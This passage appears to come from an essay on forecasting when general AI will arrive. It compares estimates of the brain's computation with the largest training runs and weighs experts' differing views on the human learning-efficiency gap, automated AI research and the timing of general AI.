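Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He cautioned that he was not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower numbers. There is no consensus. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* gives Dettmers's figure as 10²¹.

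A billion seconds is about 32 years, long enough for a person to grow up and learn a profession. Multiplying Carlsmith's per-second figures by a billion gives the arithmetic a brain does in that time. The last column allows for neurons being a thousand times more complex.

| Carlsmith's estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP over a billion seconds | With a thousandfold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 10¹³ | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
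| More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Top of the range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |

#### Is a thousandfold allowance enough?

The networks that imitate single neurons provide a rough check. The 2021 Hebrew University network had about 10 million parameters and ran once per simulated millisecond. At two operations per parameter, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ for the brain's 100 billion neurons, which is close to Dettmers's figure. The later and better-suited network has about 8,000 parameters and needs 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. This is 1,600 times Carlsmith's middle figure and 16 times the top of his range. Both totals are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with a few short dendrites. A thousandfold allowance therefore looks about right, or generous, for the middle figure,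 but applying it to the top of the range probably counts some of the same complexity twice.

#### Comparison with the largest training runs

The leading companies don't publish how much arithmetic their training takes. For the model assumed in the section on brain size, with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, it would be:

6 × 5 trillion × 100 trillion = 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The true number could be ten times lower, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, or higher, because reinforcement learning adds more arithmetic. Either way, the largest runs of 2026 probably used more arithmetic than a human lifetime, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. With the thousandfold allowance, the middle figure is about the same as the largest runs and the top figure is about 30 times higher. If the largest runs grew fourfold every year, they would reach the top figure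 in about two and a half years. They would reach even Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10³⁰ FLOP over a lifetime, in about four years.

That growth might stop, and Carlsmith notes that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that complex neurons would delay general AI by decades through hardware costs alone.

The sum measures the computation needed to run a known algorithm once. It does not include the search for the algorithm, which could take thousands of failed experiments or an idea that nobody has for 20 years. Carlsmith says repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create. He also notes that current methods use far more computation to train a system than to run it. One image classifier used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how. A developer who had as much computing power as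 the brain but used today's learning methods would end up with something like today's models.

### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think that current AI lacks something fundamental about learning. For example, Byrnes argues that no existing general-purpose learner could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, he says, the makers of self-driving cars would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did.

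Byrnes takes this as a sign that a much better algorithm exists. He guesses that it might run at human level on a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, and might even train there from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and only slightly on data efficiency. A good gaming GPU does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it could perform 10²² FLOP in about three years, but 10²⁴ would take about 300. His forecast therefore requires the brain's computation to be near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or the algorithm to need less computation than the brain. If neurons did a thousand times as much useful computation, his forecast would be much less plausible, although a data centre could still provide enough computing power.

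Bouchard instead concludes that general AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes reasonably sees no contradiction, since how much computing power the missing algorithm needs is a separate matter from how soon someone will find it. The algorithm could need little computing power and still take 30 years to find. It could also be found next year and spread quickly, as training on problems with checkable answers did in 2025.

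One reply to both of them is that nothing fundamental is missing. On this view, known methods such as world models, replay and synthetic data can close most of the gap by using more computing power on each real example. General AI would then need data centres rather than a home computer, but it wouldn't require a new idea. The experiments on training with little text fit this view, but they reduced the data needed by at most about 17-fold, and nobody has yet built a world model general enough to practise a profession in.

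#### Why Patel moved and Erdil stayed later

Patel's forecasts have changed more than once. In 2025, Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of general AI by 2040. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Patel based this forecast on the speed of progress in mathematics, the evidence that AI was already accelerating AI research, and the argument that this research is easy to check.

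Patel revised only the estimate of how long models would keep failing to learn like people once AI could work on the problem. Eleven days later, Patel was still saying that models' missing learning abilities made them less productive at work. Patel now expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reasons similarly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that limitations such as data inefficiency will "melt away" fairly quickly after companies have fully automated AI research. In the same debate, Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, disagreed about the pace. He thinks that with a fixed amount of computing power and real data, the feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research and so produces still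 better AI could run out well before it delivers ten years of progress in six months. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would work that well within three years. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) had likewise argued in March that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a sudden takeoff.

In an earlier interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for a long wait because AI is only one of many changes an economy needs. They compared it with the Industrial Revolution, which took new farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. Erdil's later date therefore doesn't depend on neurons, and it depends little on data efficiency. He even expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by the end of 2027.

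| Forecaster (November 2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all office work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time* | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
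| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Part of the ten-year gap between Patel's date and Erdil's is the time an economy takes to change after the technology exists.

### How far does the argument move a forecast?

A simple calculation shows how strong the neuron-complexity argument is. Each percentage below is the chance that a step in the argument holds if the earlier steps do. The values are illustrative, not measured.

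| Step | Sceptical | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People learn much more efficiently than AI | 95% | 95% |
| 2. The cause is computation inside neurons | 5% | 40% |
| 3. General AI needs that efficiency | 40% | 70% |
| 4. Reproducing the cause is costly or far off | 50% | 70% |
| All four | about 1% | about 19% |

To turn these into dates, suppose a forecaster who ignores the learning gap gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034, eight years from now. Suppose too that the chance is the same in every year in which it hasn't yet arrived. The chance of arrival within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/8). Finally, suppose that general AI comes 15 years later if all four steps hold. If p is the chance that they do, the new median is the value of t for which:

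(1 − p) × (1 − 2^(−t/8)) = 0.5

The formula leaves out the delayed cases because general AI can't arrive before year 15 in any of them. With the sceptical numbers, t is 8.1, so the median is about six weeks later. With the sympathetic numbers, t is 11, so the median is three years later, at the end of 2037. A delay of 50 years instead of 15 would give the same two medians but make a very late arrival more likely.

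Even a three-year delay is probably too long. The estimates favorable to the argument also imply an 8% chance (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3) that dendrites are the cause and are easy to copy, which would bring general AI forward. If it arrived within eight years in all of those cases, the median forecast would be 1.8 years later rather than three. The 40% chance for step 2 is also generous, because dendrites have so far done little for data efficiency in artificial networks.

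The learning gap shifts the forecast more if the argument doesn't specify what causes the gap. This version omits step 2 and changes step 4 to the claim that closing the gap will be slow or costly, whatever the cause. If the sceptic gives that claim a 30% chance, the whole argument is about 11% likely (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3), and the median moves a year and a half later, to the middle of 2036. If the sympathiser gives it 60%, the whole argument is about 40% likely, and the median moves more than eight years later, to 2043. The length of the delay does matter in the sympathiser's case, because the median falls after year 15. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect general AI later because of the learning gap while giving almost no weight to the complexity of neurons.

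Adding years to a forecast because of the learning gap makes sense only if the original date didn't account for the gap, and few people have such a date in mind. Someone who already expects general AI in 2040 because models can't learn on the job would be counting the gap twice if they added more years after reading how few tokens a child hears.

### Which experts to ask

Experts in different fields know about different steps. For step 1, developmental psychologists can say how many words children hear, what infants already know and how far children of a given age generalise from a few examples. Step 1 also needs machine-learning researchers, who know how well a model can do with as many words as a child hears.

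Neuroscientists have relevant expertise on step 2, but their usual experiments test only half of it. They can show that a dendrite computes something, or that an animal learns more slowly without that computation. Whether the same computation would reduce the data an artificial network needs is a machine-learning question, and the best evidence would come from the matched experiments, which nobody seems to have run. Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher, and his remark about neurons expresses a worry rather than expert testimony.

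Step 3 is mostly a question for economists and people who know particular jobs well. They can estimate how much of a job consists of common tasks, how often the job changes and how long a new employee takes to become useful. A machine-learning researcher may know exactly what a model can do and still misjudge how much of an accountant's work the model could do.

For step 4, hardware engineers can estimate how much computing power a known algorithm would need if a neuroscientist tells them how much detail it requires. Estimating how long it will take to find the algorithm is harder, because no field has a good record of predicting its own discoveries. Machine-learning researchers are still the best placed to judge whether automated research will shorten the search. Kokotajlo and Erdil both study AI progress closely and disagree about whether it will, so a forecaster would learn more from following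 their disagreement than from asking more neuroscientists about the complexity of dendrites.
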